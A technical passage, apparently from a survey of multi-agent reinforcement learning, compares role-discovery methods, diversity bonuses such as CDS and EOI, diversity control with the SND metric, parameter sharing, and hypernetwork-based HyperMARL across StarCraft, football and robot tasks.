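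Role methods did less well on another benchmark. In *HLSMAC*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 12 StarCraft maps around classical Chinese stratagems, such as luring an enemy away from its base. They ran 21 algorithms with default settings. RODE won no battles on any map, and ROMA won on only one, where its win rate was 77%. QMIX reached 88% on that map and 85% on another. The strongest algorithm, dTAPE, won battles on six maps.

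The default settings put RODE at a disadvantage because its number of roles and role interval were chosen for ordinary SMAC battles. The new maps also add special abilities, such as burrowing or taking control of an enemy unit, whose value may not become apparent in the first 50,000 steps. Nearly 80% of all combinations of algorithm and map ended without a win, so the zero win rates don't show that roles in particular caused the failures. But Hong and colleagues provide no evidence that role methods do better when a task requires a plan.

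*ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies role discovery to a team of three language-model agents that answer questions by searching documents. Like RODE, it groups behaviour by its consequences. It describes each turn in earlier team play by 30 numbers, such as how often the agent has searched or found evidence, and trains an encoder to predict the agent's next action, its later success in finding evidence and the final reward. K-means groups the encoder's outputs, and a fixed procedure matches each group to a written instruction for a Researcher, Coordinator, Verifier or Analyst.

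The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on two sets of questions that require several pieces of evidence:

| Source of the three agents' roles | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier team play | 31.5 | 49.0 |
| No roles | 20.0 | 38.0 |
| Written by hand | 13.0 | 31.5 |
| Random role instructions | 16.5 | 36.0 |
| Earlier team play, but shuffled | 8.5 | 42.3 |

Hand-written roles did worse than no roles, so simply naming jobs does not help. Shuffling the learned roles severely hurt performance on MuSiQue but left the team above the no-role score on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so it is unclear how much the exact assignment matters. The controls used the same underlying model and evaluation but may not have used the same training objective. ExRole's objective also gives separate credit for each turn, which may explain some of the gain.

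Liu and colleagues also varied which agent had which role and the order in which the agents spoke. The agents' behaviour followed their roles, with Researchers searching in 97% of their turns and Verifiers in 61%. Each role comes with a written instruction, so this mainly confirms that the model follows its instructions. The designer supplied the four job titles, the instruction templates and the speaking order, while the data determined which patterns of behaviour became roles. As in StarCraft, good training without roles could produce better results. R1-Searcher, a single search agent built on a different model, answered 47.5% and 64.5% of the questions correctly.

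## CDS: rewarding agents for being distinguishable

A *diversity bonus* rewards agents for being different, which neither ROMA nor RODE does. The bonus grows as agents become easier to tell apart. The team trains on the task reward plus β times the bonus, so β sets how much being different counts relative to the task.

*MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) used a related idea to make whole teams explore. At the start of each episode, a small network draws a random code z, which every agent receives until the episode ends. A mutual-information term in the training objective favours behaviour from which an observer could infer z, so different codes come to produce different team plans. In a ten-step game, MAVEN learned to get the maximum payoff of 13, while QMIX got stuck at 10. However, the differences are between episodes, and MAVEN does not reward teammates for acting differently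 from each other.

*The Emergence of Individuality* (Jiang and Lu, 2020) applied the bonus to individual agents. Its method, EOI, trains a classifier to guess which agent made a given observation. Agent i then receives r + α p(i | oᵢ), where p(i | oᵢ) is the probability the classifier gives to the right answer. Small differences grow because agents that drift towards different places become easier to identify and receive more reward. In one test, four firefighters shared a tank with four units of water. QMIX agents put out nearby fires until the water ran out. With EOI, two agents pumped more water from a river while the other two fought fires in different areas. In small games like this one, each agent had its own network.

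### Deriving the bonus

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed a diversity bonus for agents that share most of their network. Their method, CDS, starts from the mutual information between an agent's identity and its trajectory τ, the full sequence of its observations and actions. (ROMA used mutual information too, but between an agent's role and its history.) The quantity is high if someone who saw a trajectory could tell which agent produced it:

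I(τ; id) = E[log(p(τ | id) / p(τ))]

A trajectory's probability is a product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

I(τ; id) = E[log(p(o₀ | id) / p(o₀)) + Σₜ log(p(aₜ | τₜ, id) / p(aₜ | τₜ)) + Σₜ log(p(oₜ₊₁ | τₜ, aₜ, id) / p(oₜ₊₁ | τₜ, aₜ))]

Here τₜ is the history up to step t. The environment alone determines the first observation, so CDS drops the term for o₀. The sum over actions measures how much an agent's identity reveals about what it will do, and the sum over observations measures how much it reveals about what the agent will see next.

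The action part of the bonus requires a probability for each action. CDS agents normally take the action with the highest score, which would hide how close the other actions came. Li and colleagues therefore use a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities and gives higher-scoring actions more weight. This part of the bonus is the KL divergence between each agent's probabilities and the average over all agents, given the same history.

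Suppose two football agents can pass or shoot. The table shows the bonus for each agent, using natural logarithms:

| Agent 1 (pass, shoot) | Agent 2 (pass, shoot) | Average | Action bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 |

In the third row, agent 1's bonus is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. The bonus is close to zero when the agents have only slight preferences, and it can reach log 2 when they confidently choose opposite actions. With n agents, the maximum is log n.

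All the probabilities in a row refer to the same history, so the action part rewards only behavioural diversity, not differences that come from the players' positions.

Using a plain average assumes that a history does not reveal which agent it belongs to, which becomes less true as CDS makes the agents more distinguishable. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and also tried estimating the agent's identity from its history, but the plain average worked better on the StarCraft map 6h_vs_8z.

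For the observation part, CDS trains two networks to predict an agent's next observation o′. One of them, q, receives the agent's identity, and the other, q₂, does not. The complete bonus is

r_I = E_id[β₂ D_KL(softmax(β₁Q(· | τ, id)) ‖ p(· | τ)) + β₁ log q(o′ | τ, a, id) − log q₂(o′ | τ, a)]

With β₁ = 1, the last two terms measure how much knowing which agent is acting improves the prediction. If all agents have identical bodies, the same action after the same history should have a similar result. Knowing the agent's identity can then help predict only what depends on things the history leaves out, such as where its teammates usually are.

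Li and colleagues did not set β₁ to 1 in any of their main experiments. In football and on the StarCraft map corridor, they used 0.5, which makes the observation part equal to

½(log q − log q₂) − ½ log q₂

The second half of this expression rewards observations that are hard to predict, whichever agent makes them, so in these tasks CDS is partly a curiosity bonus. On several other maps β₁ was 2, which instead favours observations that are easy to predict once the agent is known.

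EOI rewards each agent individually for being recognisable, whereas CDS averages the bonus over the agents and adds it to the team reward. CDS trains with the mixing network of QPLEX, a value-decomposition method that can represent a wider range of team values than QMIX.

### A shared score and an individual score

A bonus for different behaviour is of little use if the network has trouble producing it. CDS therefore calculates each agent's score for an action as the sum of a shared and an individual part:

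Qᵢ(a | τᵢ) = Q_shared(a | τᵢ) + Q_own,ᵢ(a | τᵢ)

All agents use the same encoder, which summarises an agent's history in 64 numbers. A shared layer turns this summary into one score per action, and each agent also has its own layer of the same size, which produces a correction to each score. With the 19 actions in football, each agent's own layer has 64 × 19 + 19 = 1,235 weights.

The agents receive no ID as input. Each agent's own layers break the symmetry between agents, because they start with different random weights and only that agent trains them.

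Without any restriction, the individual layers could learn everything by themselves, and agents would lose the benefit of each other's experience. CDS discourages this with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the individual part:

L = L_TD + λ Σᵢ L₁(Q_own,ᵢ)

L_TD is the usual temporal-difference error, with the bonus added to the reward. An L1 penalty shrinks small values as strongly as large ones, so individual corrections become zero unless they improve the result enough to outweigh the penalty. Suppose the shared scores are 1.0 for passing and 0.8 for shooting. Adding a correction of 0.3 to one agent's shooting score makes that agent shoot, and its other corrections can stay at zero. Li and colleagues describe the aim as being diverse only when necessary.

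### Four agents and four rooms

Li and colleagues first tested CDS on Pac-Men, a harder version of a game from Jiang and Lu's paper. Four agents start in a central room, with a corridor on each side leading to an outer room. Each outer room contains three dots, and new dots appear only after the agents have emptied all four outer rooms. The corridors have lengths of 4, 8, 8 and 12, but an agent sees only the 5 × 5 area around it, so three of the rooms are hard to find. The team earns 1 for each dot eaten and loses 0.1 for each step in which no agent eats one.

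The agents can easily get stuck going to the nearest room. Once they have all learned to go there, they compete for the same three dots and have little reason to explore further. With CDS, each agent learned to go to a different room, and the team learned the best strategy faster than with MAVEN or EOI.

To see which part of the network was responsible, Li and colleagues compared how much the individual and shared scores varied between actions. The scores that vary more have more influence on which action the agent chooses. The individual scores had much more influence in the central room and corridors than in the outer rooms, where the shared scores dominated. The agents had evidently learned separate routes but the same way of searching for dots.

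This division between individual and shared knowledge is clearer than what the StarCraft replays of ROMA and RODE show. The designer did not specify which agent should go where, or that knowledge of routes should be individual and knowledge of searching shared. But the game suits the bonus unusually well, because it has exactly one room per agent and the team does best when its members separate.

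### Football and StarCraft results

Li and colleagues tested CDS on three attacking scenarios in Google Research Football: three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, the same contest on a full field, and a difficult counterattack. Teams received a reward of 100 for winning and −1 otherwise. CDS outperformed QMIX, QPLEX, MAVEN and EOI in all three scenarios. In one counterattack, a player without the ball drew away the defenders and goalkeeper while another received a pass across the penalty area and scored.

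CDS also beat these baselines on four super-hard StarCraft maps (corridor, MMM2, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z). On two hard maps, 5m_vs_6m and 3s_vs_5z, it did about as well as the baselines. Li and colleagues suggest that these maps require agents to act alike. On corridor, the CDS agents learned to sacrifice one Zealot as a decoy, as RODE's agents had done. However, the comparison did not include MAPPO, and better-tuned versions of QMIX also win most battles on the super-hard maps.

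Li and colleagues removed parts of CDS to find out what each contributed:

| Variant | Football counterattack | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| No action part in the bonus | Smallest drop among the changes to the bonus | Smallest drop of all variants |
| Bonus for surprising observations only, regardless of identity | Clearly worse than CDS | About the same as QPLEX |
| No L1 penalty | About the same as MAVEN | About the same as QPLEX |
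| Everything shared, with agent IDs as input | Worse than QPLEX | Acceptable |

Without the L1 penalty, performance fell to the level of weaker baselines, even though the agents still had their bonus and their individual layers. Li and colleagues conclude that too much diversity harms cooperation. Another possible reason is that the individual layers learned things the shared layer could have learned from every agent's data. The results are consistent with both explanations.

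The fully shared version is close to QPLEX with a diversity bonus, since the QPLEX baseline also received agent IDs. The bonus therefore seems to have made a fully shared network worse in football. One likely reason is the interference between agents that Tessera and colleagues measured in their toy games, since the bonus rewards agents for responding differently to the same history. The milder result on corridor suggests that the team needs fewer individual differences there.

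Most of the advantage of CDS seems to have come from combining the observation part of its bonus with a network that limits differences between agents. The action part mattered least, although it measures behavioural diversity most directly. A bonus for surprise alone did not help on corridor, so curiosity alone does not explain the advantage.

### Rewards for useless differences

A team trained with a diversity bonus maximises a combination of the task reward and the bonus. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that the best policy for this combined reward may not be the best for the original task. They add that the bonus can interact badly with the task reward and may need extensive retuning for each new task. Their method sets the amount of diversity through the network and leaves the reward unchanged.

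In Pac-Men, Li and colleagues set β = 0.15 and β₂ = 1. If four agents are each certain of a different action, the action part is log 4 = 1.39, which adds 0.21 to the reward at every step. This is about twice the penalty of 0.1 for a step when nobody eats so, ignoring the observation part, a team could in principle eat nothing and still have a positive total. This does no harm in Pac-Men, because agents that spread out to eat can also collect the bonus. It becomes a problem when a task requires agents to do the same thing, such as attacking one enemy together.

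Research on single agents has identified similar problems. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025), which trains robots to solve tasks in varied ways, warns that adding a diversity reward to a task reward can produce "distinct but useless behaviors", such as reaching for several different wrong targets. It also notes that a diversity reward arrives at every step, while a task reward may come only after success. When a robot explores somewhere new, the network that identifies its behaviour has not been trained on data from there, so the diversity reward drops and the robot learns to stay where it is.

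EOI could have the same problem, because it encourages agents to visit observations they already know. CDS is less prone to it in football and on corridor, where its weights also reward surprise.

No single weight on a diversity score is safe in every setting. In simulations that added such a score to a reward, *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that too small a weight may fail to produce diversity, while too large a weight makes low-reward policies optimal.

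CDS addresses the objection with an L1 penalty on every departure from the shared policy. This limits useless differences but does not restore the original objective, since the penalty is an additional term that does not measure whether a difference helps the team. The balance still depends on choosing β well, and Li and colleagues adjusted it for individual StarCraft maps. It ranged from 0.1 on corridor and 6h_vs_8z to 0.01 on 5m_vs_6m, where CDS had no clear advantage. That map rewards acting alike, and the best bonus there was apparently close to zero. Football needed less adjustment, and they used the settings they had tuned on one scenario for all three.

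Jiang and Lu found that a large α harmed the task reward even in their own version of Pac-Men. In larger tasks, including ten-against-ten football, they dealt with this by reducing α steadily to zero during training. The bonus encourages agents to differ early on, and the final stage of training optimises only the task reward. This removes the bias from the objective, though agents may already have settled into a poor strategy.

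Their classifier can also reward agents that have not learned to behave differently. If an observation contains the agent's ID, the classifier can identify the agent from that alone, and every agent gets the bonus whatever it does. Jiang and Lu therefore left the ID out of the classifier's input when they trained larger teams with a shared network.

*Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (Mai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests a variant of Pac-Men in which spreading out is a mistake. One room has the most dots, and the game lasts only 17 steps, too few for a single agent to clear that room. The best plan is to send two agents there and leave another room empty. EOI's agents still dispersed to four different rooms. Mai and colleagues' own method, which gives agents ranked rewards and adjusts those rewards to raise the team's score, found the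 best plan. They report that the other algorithms also missed it, so the bonus may not be the only reason EOI failed.

### Sharing and separate networks in football

The football results raise the question of how much parameter sharing had limited the teams' performance. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, compared shared and separate networks in six short scenarios, using five policy-gradient algorithms. Their richer set of input features included an agent ID.

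Averaged over the algorithms, separate networks did slightly better in some scenarios but worse in the two counterattacks. They also took considerably longer to train. Their advantage appeared mainly in scenarios with few players, which broadly agrees with what Fu and colleagues found in football. In counterattacks, the algorithm controls ten players but only four start near the action, so most of the separate networks probably collect little useful experience. Results in full matches followed a similar pattern.

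Sharing also did not prevent a rough division of labour. Song and colleagues used shared networks for their main experiments on full matches, and the successful teams all learned similar tactics. One player attacked the weak point in the defence while teammates distracted the opposing defenders. When the opponents had the ball, the team's own defenders moved forward together to catch attackers offside. Being in different positions was probably enough for players with the same policy to do different jobs, as in Gupta and colleagues' pursuit game.

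The same experiments included versions of QMIX and QPLEX with the CDS bonus. The table compares their win rates, in percent, with those of MAPPO and of MAT, a transformer that chooses the players' actions one after another and needs central control during matches:

| Scenario | QMIX with CDS bonus | QPLEX with CDS bonus | MAPPO | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper | 86.9 | 81.9 | 90.0 | 88.5 |
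| Corner | 20.0 | 28.8 | 50.5 | 71.0 |
| Hard counterattack | 56.3 | 33.8 | 81.3 | 87.0 |
| Full match, five a side | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.0 | 99.3 |
| Full match, eleven a side | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.4 | 59.7 |

MAPPO has no diversity bonus, yet it did far better in all but the simplest of these scenarios. A bonus is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good football. But the comparison does not isolate the bonus's effect, because Song and colleagues did not test QMIX and QPLEX without the bonus. They attribute the gap to a general weakness of value-based methods with many players.

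The scale of the rewards may also have mattered. Song and colleagues took their settings for these two algorithms from CDS, where the reward for a win was 100, but they describe a reward of only 1 for a goal. If they did not reduce the bonus to match, it would have been far larger relative to the reward for scoring than Li and colleagues intended.

### Identity bonuses and role bonuses since 2025

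Two later comparisons suggest that identity bonuses are unreliable, although both come from developers of competing methods. Mai and colleagues found that CDS and EOI came close to their own method on the StarCraft maps 3s_vs_5z and 8m_vs_9m but were highly unstable on 5m_vs_6m and 2c_vs_64zg. MAPPO gave fairly high and stable results on all the maps.

*R3DM* tested CDS on SMACv2, where CDS earned lower returns than the R3DM method in every battle tested. The paper attributes this to the CDS bonus, which it says pushes each agent towards its own distinct trajectory and leads to "fragmented behaviors" that do not fit together. SMACv2 is a hard case for a bonus tied to agent identity because its unit types are random. Agent 3 may be a healer in one battle and a front-line fighter in the next, so behaviour characteristic of agent 3 may not help in both.

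R3DM's bonus has almost the same form as the one in CDS, with an action part and an observation part, but it uses a learned role in place of the agent's identity. Two agents with the same role therefore have no incentive to differ, and an agent can behave differently after its role changes. An ablation on 3s5z_vs_3s6z removed the contrastive learning that normally keeps R3DM's roles distinct but kept the bonus. This version still beat ACORM, the role method that R3DM extends, so rewarding differences between roles improved results, at least on that map.

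## DiCo: setting the amount of behavioural difference in advance

Bettini and colleagues proposed Diversity Control (DiCo) as an alternative to diversity bonuses, whose weight does not determine how different the agents become. With DiCo, the designer picks a number for the team's behavioural diversity, and the method scales the agents' policies to match it. This only works with a measure of diversity that has a definite meaning.

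### Measuring difference in a team

DiCo uses SND, which averages the distances between agents' action distributions. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, designed it for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as forces and speeds. Their distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort it takes to reshape one distribution into the other, counting how much probability moves and how far. For two Gaussian distributions over a single number, with means μ and standard deviations σ, it is

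W₂ = √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²)

KL divergence is a poor measure of behavioural difference because trained policies often become almost deterministic. As two distributions narrow around different means, their KL divergence grows to infinity, however close the means are. The Wasserstein distance instead approaches the difference between the means.

Suppose three robots steer with one number between −1 (hard left) and 1 (hard right), and their policies have equal standard deviations. The table gives their mean actions for two observations (the numbers are invented):

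| Observation | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Distances (1–2, 1–3, 2–3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Goal on the right | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2 |

If both observations are equally common, SND is 0.5. If only a quarter of the observations contain an obstacle, the same three policies have an SND of 0.35. SND therefore depends on where the team goes as well as on its policies.

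It also depends on how many agents have the same role. For n agents in K equal groups, with identical behaviour within each group and a distance x between any two groups,

SND = x · n(K − 1) / (K(n − 1))

Bettini and colleagues trained robots to reach two goals, with half the team assigned to each. SND fell from 1.49 with two robots to 0.98 with four and 0.81 with eight, although there were still only two goals. When each robot had its own goal, SND stayed nearly constant, at 1.51 with two robots and 1.43 with eight. A low SND can therefore mean either similar policies across the team or several agents sharing each goal.

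SND can also reveal differences that do not affect the reward. In one experiment, two robots flew in formation, and one had a shape that could shield the other from wind. Robots with separate networks learned the shielding formation when wind appeared. After the wind stopped, they earned no more than robots with a shared network, but their SND showed that they still behaved differently. When the wind returned, they immediately earned the maximum reward again.

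### Role diversity as a guide to sharing

*Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure to help designers decide whether agents should share a network. Its action-based role diversity averages each agent's action probabilities over a period of time, then compares the averages using the KL divergence in both directions. For example, two footballers who pass the ball back and forth do opposite things at each step, but over time they have the same role.

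Unlike SND, role diversity uses what each agent saw during play, so it can be positive even for agents with identical policies.

Hu and colleagues trained teams with and without parameter sharing, using the additive value decomposition of Sunehag and colleagues. The table lists ten StarCraft maps in order of role diversity. The last two columns give the reward gained with and without sharing beyond a common early level. The maps whose names begin with 1s1m1h1M have four units of different types.

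| Map | Role diversity | No sharing | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4m_vs_5m | 9.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 4m_vs_3z | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.3 |
| 2m | 12.2 | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_3z | 13.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_4z | 15.8 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 18.7 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| 4m_vs_4z | 19.3 | 12.7 | 8.4 |
| 1c1s1z_vs_1c1s3z | 22.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_5z | 22.5 | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 32.5 | 4.5 | 1.2 |

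The rule "share if role diversity is below 15" gives the better arrangement on nine of these maps. But the threshold comes from the same results it is meant to predict, and on two of the nine maps the arrangements differ by only 0.2. The threshold also fails in a simpler environment where particles move around a plane. Separate networks did much better (53.2 to 15.9) on a task with a role diversity of 17.6, while sharing did slightly better (59.2 to 57.3) on one with a role diversity of 17.8.

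The measure is also better suited to explaining a result than to predicting one, because Hu and colleagues calculated it from teams that had already trained without parameter sharing. A designer would have to complete one of the two training runs before using it to choose between them, so it would save little work.

The experiments also confirm a limit of SePS, which groups agents before training. On 3s_vs_4z, SePS put the three identical Stalkers in one group, and the team gained 1.2, compared with 4.5 for separate networks. The identical units evidently needed different policies on this map, but this was not apparent in the data from random actions.

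### Shared policies that rely on cues

Agents with a low SND can still do different jobs, because a shared policy can respond to differences in what they observe. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) call this "apparent heterogeneity" in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*. They compared it with HetGPPO, which gives each robot its own network and lets nearby robots exchange observations. In simulations and with real robots, HetGPPO coped better with noise than GPPO, its counterpart in which the robots share a network.

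Two tasks in the SND paper show when observed cues are enough for agents with a shared policy to behave differently. In the first, a rigid bar connects a large robot and a small one, and the pair must pass through a wall with a large gap and a small one. The robots do not observe their own sizes. With a shared policy they never got through, because the policy had no information about which robot should take which gap. With separate networks they succeeded. Their SND fell during training, since they needed to differ only while lining up with the gaps.

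In the second task, the robots are identical but the bar has an off-centre weight, so the same force moves them differently. The shared policy could infer from a robot's observations which end of the bar the robot was on. Both the shared policy and separate networks reached the maximum reward.

Bettini and colleagues then added random noise to the trained robots' observations, and the shared policy lost more reward than the separate ones. A robot with its own network has its role stored in its weights, but a shared policy has to infer the role from each observation, and noise can make it infer the wrong one.

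This is a weakness of inferred roles, not of every shared network. An agent ID, which sensor noise need not affect, would have distinguished the two robots in the first task. The noise also made the positions of the gap and the goal less certain, so mistaken roles may not explain the whole loss.

### Scaling the individual part

DiCo builds each agent's policy from a shared part π_s and an individual deviation δᵢ, which comes from the agent's own network:

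πᵢ(o) = π_s(o) + (SND_target / SND_measured) × δᵢ(o)

SND_measured is the diversity of the deviations before scaling. The shared part cancels out of the distance between any two policies, and the scaling factor multiplies every distance equally, so the team's SND equals the target.

In the steering example, suppose the shared part is 0.2 when there is an obstacle ahead. The deviations are then 0.4, 0.4 and −0.8. If the target is 0.25, half the current SND, DiCo halves the deviations, and the robots steer at 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2. The average distance falls from 0.8 to 0.4 for this observation and from 0.2 to 0.1 for the other, so SND is now 0.25. A target of zero gives ordinary full sharing.

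During training, DiCo estimates SND from recent observations and updates the estimate gradually. The scaling factor stays fixed after training. Since SND is an average, the agents can learn where to differ and where to act alike, as long as the average matches the chosen value.

In CDS, an agent's individual part can shrink to zero when it is useless, but DiCo forces agents to differ by the full amount set in advance, even though they receive no reward for doing so.

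DiCo leaves the task reward unchanged, but it adds a term to the training loss that penalises outputs outside the permitted range. Bettini and colleagues included this penalty because agents could otherwise meet the target with differences that never affect their movements. If the target in the steering example were 1.0, for instance, the third robot's output for an obstacle would be −1.4, which the simulator would cut off at −1.

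### What agents did at different settings

Bettini and colleagues tested DiCo on small teams that move around a plane, with three to five training runs per setting:

| Task | Agents | SND targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two different goals | 2 | 0 to 1.5 | At 0, both stopped midway between the goals. Higher targets raised the reward, but training became unstable at 1.5 |
| Reach the same goal | 2 | 0 to 1 | Best at 0. At 1, only one agent reached the goal |
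| Eat four pieces of food | 4 | 0 and 6 | At 0, the group ate one piece at a time. At 6, each agent went straight to a different piece |
| Explore an area | 3 | 0 and 5 | At 0, the agents stayed together. At 5, they spread out and covered more ground |
| Tag a moving opponent | 2 | 0, 0.3 and 0.6 | At 0.6, the reward nearly doubled |
| Push a box from inside | 4 | 0, 0.1 and 1.2 | Learning was fastest at 0 and 0.1, and slower at 1.2 |

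With the amount of difference set in advance, agents with two different goals learned to differ most when they were between the goals, where they had to move in opposite directions, and least where both goals lay in the same direction. Without a set amount, agents with individual parts sometimes differed where it did not help.

The tag experiment produced the most varied tactics. Both the fully shared team and the team with no diversity target simply chased the opponent along the shortest path. The second team had an SND of about 0.3, and setting DiCo to 0.3 gave the same reward. With a target of 0.6, new tactics appeared:

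- One agent chased the opponent around an obstacle while the other went the long way to cut it off.
- One agent drove the opponent into a corner and the other closed the way out.
- One agent blocked half the field from a distance, which left the opponent less room to escape the other.

The unconstrained team could have represented these tactics too, but its training did not find them. The target ruled out the simple chase and steered training towards better tactics. However, the opponent stopped learning after 3 million steps, so the tactics might do less well against one that could adapt.

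Bettini and colleagues compared DiCo with full sharing and with unconstrained individual policies, but not with methods that use a diversity bonus, such as CDS and EOI. Their results show that setting SND can help, but not whether it works better than those methods.

### Choosing the target

DiCo replaces the weight on a bonus with another number that the designer has to choose. In one task from the SND paper, Bettini and colleagues could calculate it. Four agents steer a rowing boat, two on each side, and each applies a force between −1 and 1. To turn as fast as possible, the two sides have to push in opposite directions with full force. The agents know which way the boat points and where it should point, but not which side they are on. The solution has two groups at a distance of 2, so the formula gives

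SND = 2 × 4 × (2 − 1) / (2 × (4 − 1)) ≈ 1.33

The team with this target learned fastest and earned the most reward. Targets of 0.5 and 2 gave worse results. Unconstrained agents found similar behaviour but took longer, and a shared network with agent IDs converged to a worse solution.

This target determines most of the solution. With forces between −1 and 1, the mean actions of four agents can be at most 1.33 apart on average, and they reach 1.33 only when two agents are at each extreme. The target therefore fixed the even split and the full force in advance. The agents still had to learn which of them belonged together and when to reverse direction.

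A target that works for one team may not suit a larger one. With two equal groups that take opposite actions, the right target is 2 for two agents, 1.33 for four and 1.14 for eight. If every new agent has a new job, the target may hardly change. The designer therefore needs to know how many agents will do each job, but designers rarely know the solution in such detail. The published DiCo experiments used no more than four agents, and Tessera and colleagues had difficulty finding good settings for teams of more than two.

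Bettini and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a target takes knowledge of the task. They suggest training unconstrained agents first and using their SND as a guide, or setting a minimum or maximum instead of an exact value. They also suggest an outer loop that adjusts the target automatically, but it would have to retrain the team for each new value.

### When a task rewards difference

A more basic question is whether a task rewards difference at all. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, answer it for teams that divide their effort among several tasks. Agent i puts effort rᵢⱼ into task j, and each agent's efforts add up to 1. An inner function T turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and an outer function U combines the scores into the team reward:

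R = U(T(r₁₁, …, rₙ₁), …, T(r₁ₘ, …, rₙₘ))

The *heterogeneity gain* is the best reward when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward when they must all divide it the same way.

The answer depends mainly on whether T favours unequal effort. Suppose two agents put a total effort of 1 into a task. If the score is the sum of their squared efforts, one agent working alone scores 1 and an even split scores 0.5, so unequal effort is better. If the score is the sum of the square roots of their efforts, the even split is better because it scores 1.41, while one agent working alone still scores 1.

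Mathematicians call functions of the first kind Schur-convex and those of the second kind Schur-concave. Amir and colleagues prove that the gain is zero whenever T is Schur-concave. If T is strictly Schur-convex and the team reward rises with every task score, the gain is positive, unless the best plan shared by all agents sends them all to a single task.

They also work out cases where T and U are a minimum, an average or a maximum. Suppose two agents have to cover two goals. Each goal needs only one committed agent, so T is the maximum effort. The team is only as successful as its less well covered goal, so U is the minimum score.

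| Plan | Score for goal 1 | Score for goal 2 | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents split their effort evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both agents choose goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each agent chooses a different goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best identical plan earns 0.5 and the best plan overall earns 1, so the gain is 0.5. Amir and colleagues trained shared and separate networks on this game and measured a gain of 0.504. If T is the average effort instead, half effort from each agent is worth as much as full effort from one, and the gain disappears. It also disappears if U is the maximum, because covering one goal is then enough.

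In a version where agents move towards the goals, only the two combinations of T and U identified by the theory, out of nine, produced a clear gain. Separate networks did slightly worse when the whole team had to choose the same goal, because they took longer to learn to act alike. The theory also held in a football drill where one agent had to attend to the ball and the other to an opponent, although the reward for doing so was only part of the total.

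A positive gain does not mean that agents need separate networks. When Amir and colleagues gave the moving agents sensors to detect one another, the advantage of separate networks shrank as the sensors' range increased. Agents with a shared policy could then see where their teammates were and choose different goals.

The theory covers only how the reward combines agents' efforts, but how the environment responds to their actions can also make different behaviour useful. In DiCo's tag experiment, different behaviour helped even though the team was rewarded only for touching one opponent and had no separate tasks to divide, because an opponent that runs from one agent can run into another. Amir and colleagues leave open when such dynamics favour difference. Even where their theory applies, a positive gain shows only that identical behaviour is not the best plan, and the designer still has to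 find a value for SND.

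## HyperMARL: separate behaviours generated by one network

HyperMARL produces different behaviour without a diversity bonus or a preset SND. Tessera and colleagues built it to follow up their toy games. In those games, a shared network divided the work better, and with less gradient conflict, when it received only an agent ID. In most tasks, however, an agent also needs its observations, so HyperMARL feeds the ID into a hypernetwork, which outputs the weights of that agent's policy, and feeds the observation only into the policy.

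ROMA also has a hypernetwork, but it generates only the last layer of a network, from a role that changes at every step. HyperMARL usually generates the whole policy from an input that depends only on which agent is acting.

### From an ID to a set of weights

If eᵢ is a vector that stands for agent i, the agent's policy weights are

θᵢ = f(eᵢ; ψ)

where f is the hypernetwork and ψ its weights. Training adjusts ψ, and the policy weights change as a result. In some experiments, a second hypernetwork generates the agents' value networks in the same way.

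In the linear version, eᵢ is agent i's one-hot ID, and θᵢ = eᵢW + b. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the matrix W picks out one row, so agent i's weights are row i of W plus a vector b that all agents share. The agents therefore have a common network, b, to which each adds its own full-size set of corrections. Without b, the agents would share no weights, and no agent's experience would affect another's.

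The other version of the hypernetwork is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a network with a hidden layer. Here eᵢ is an embedding, a short list of numbers trained along with ψ. The embedding passes through a hidden layer, usually of 64 units, and a final layer outputs all the weights of agent i's policy. Every agent's policy depends on the whole hypernetwork, so the agents share far more than in the linear version. The embeddings start at right angles to one another, which breaks the symmetry between agents.

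### Splitting the gradient in two

A policy-gradient method first works out how each agent's policy weights should change. For agent i, this direction is

Zᵢ = E[A(h, a) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)]

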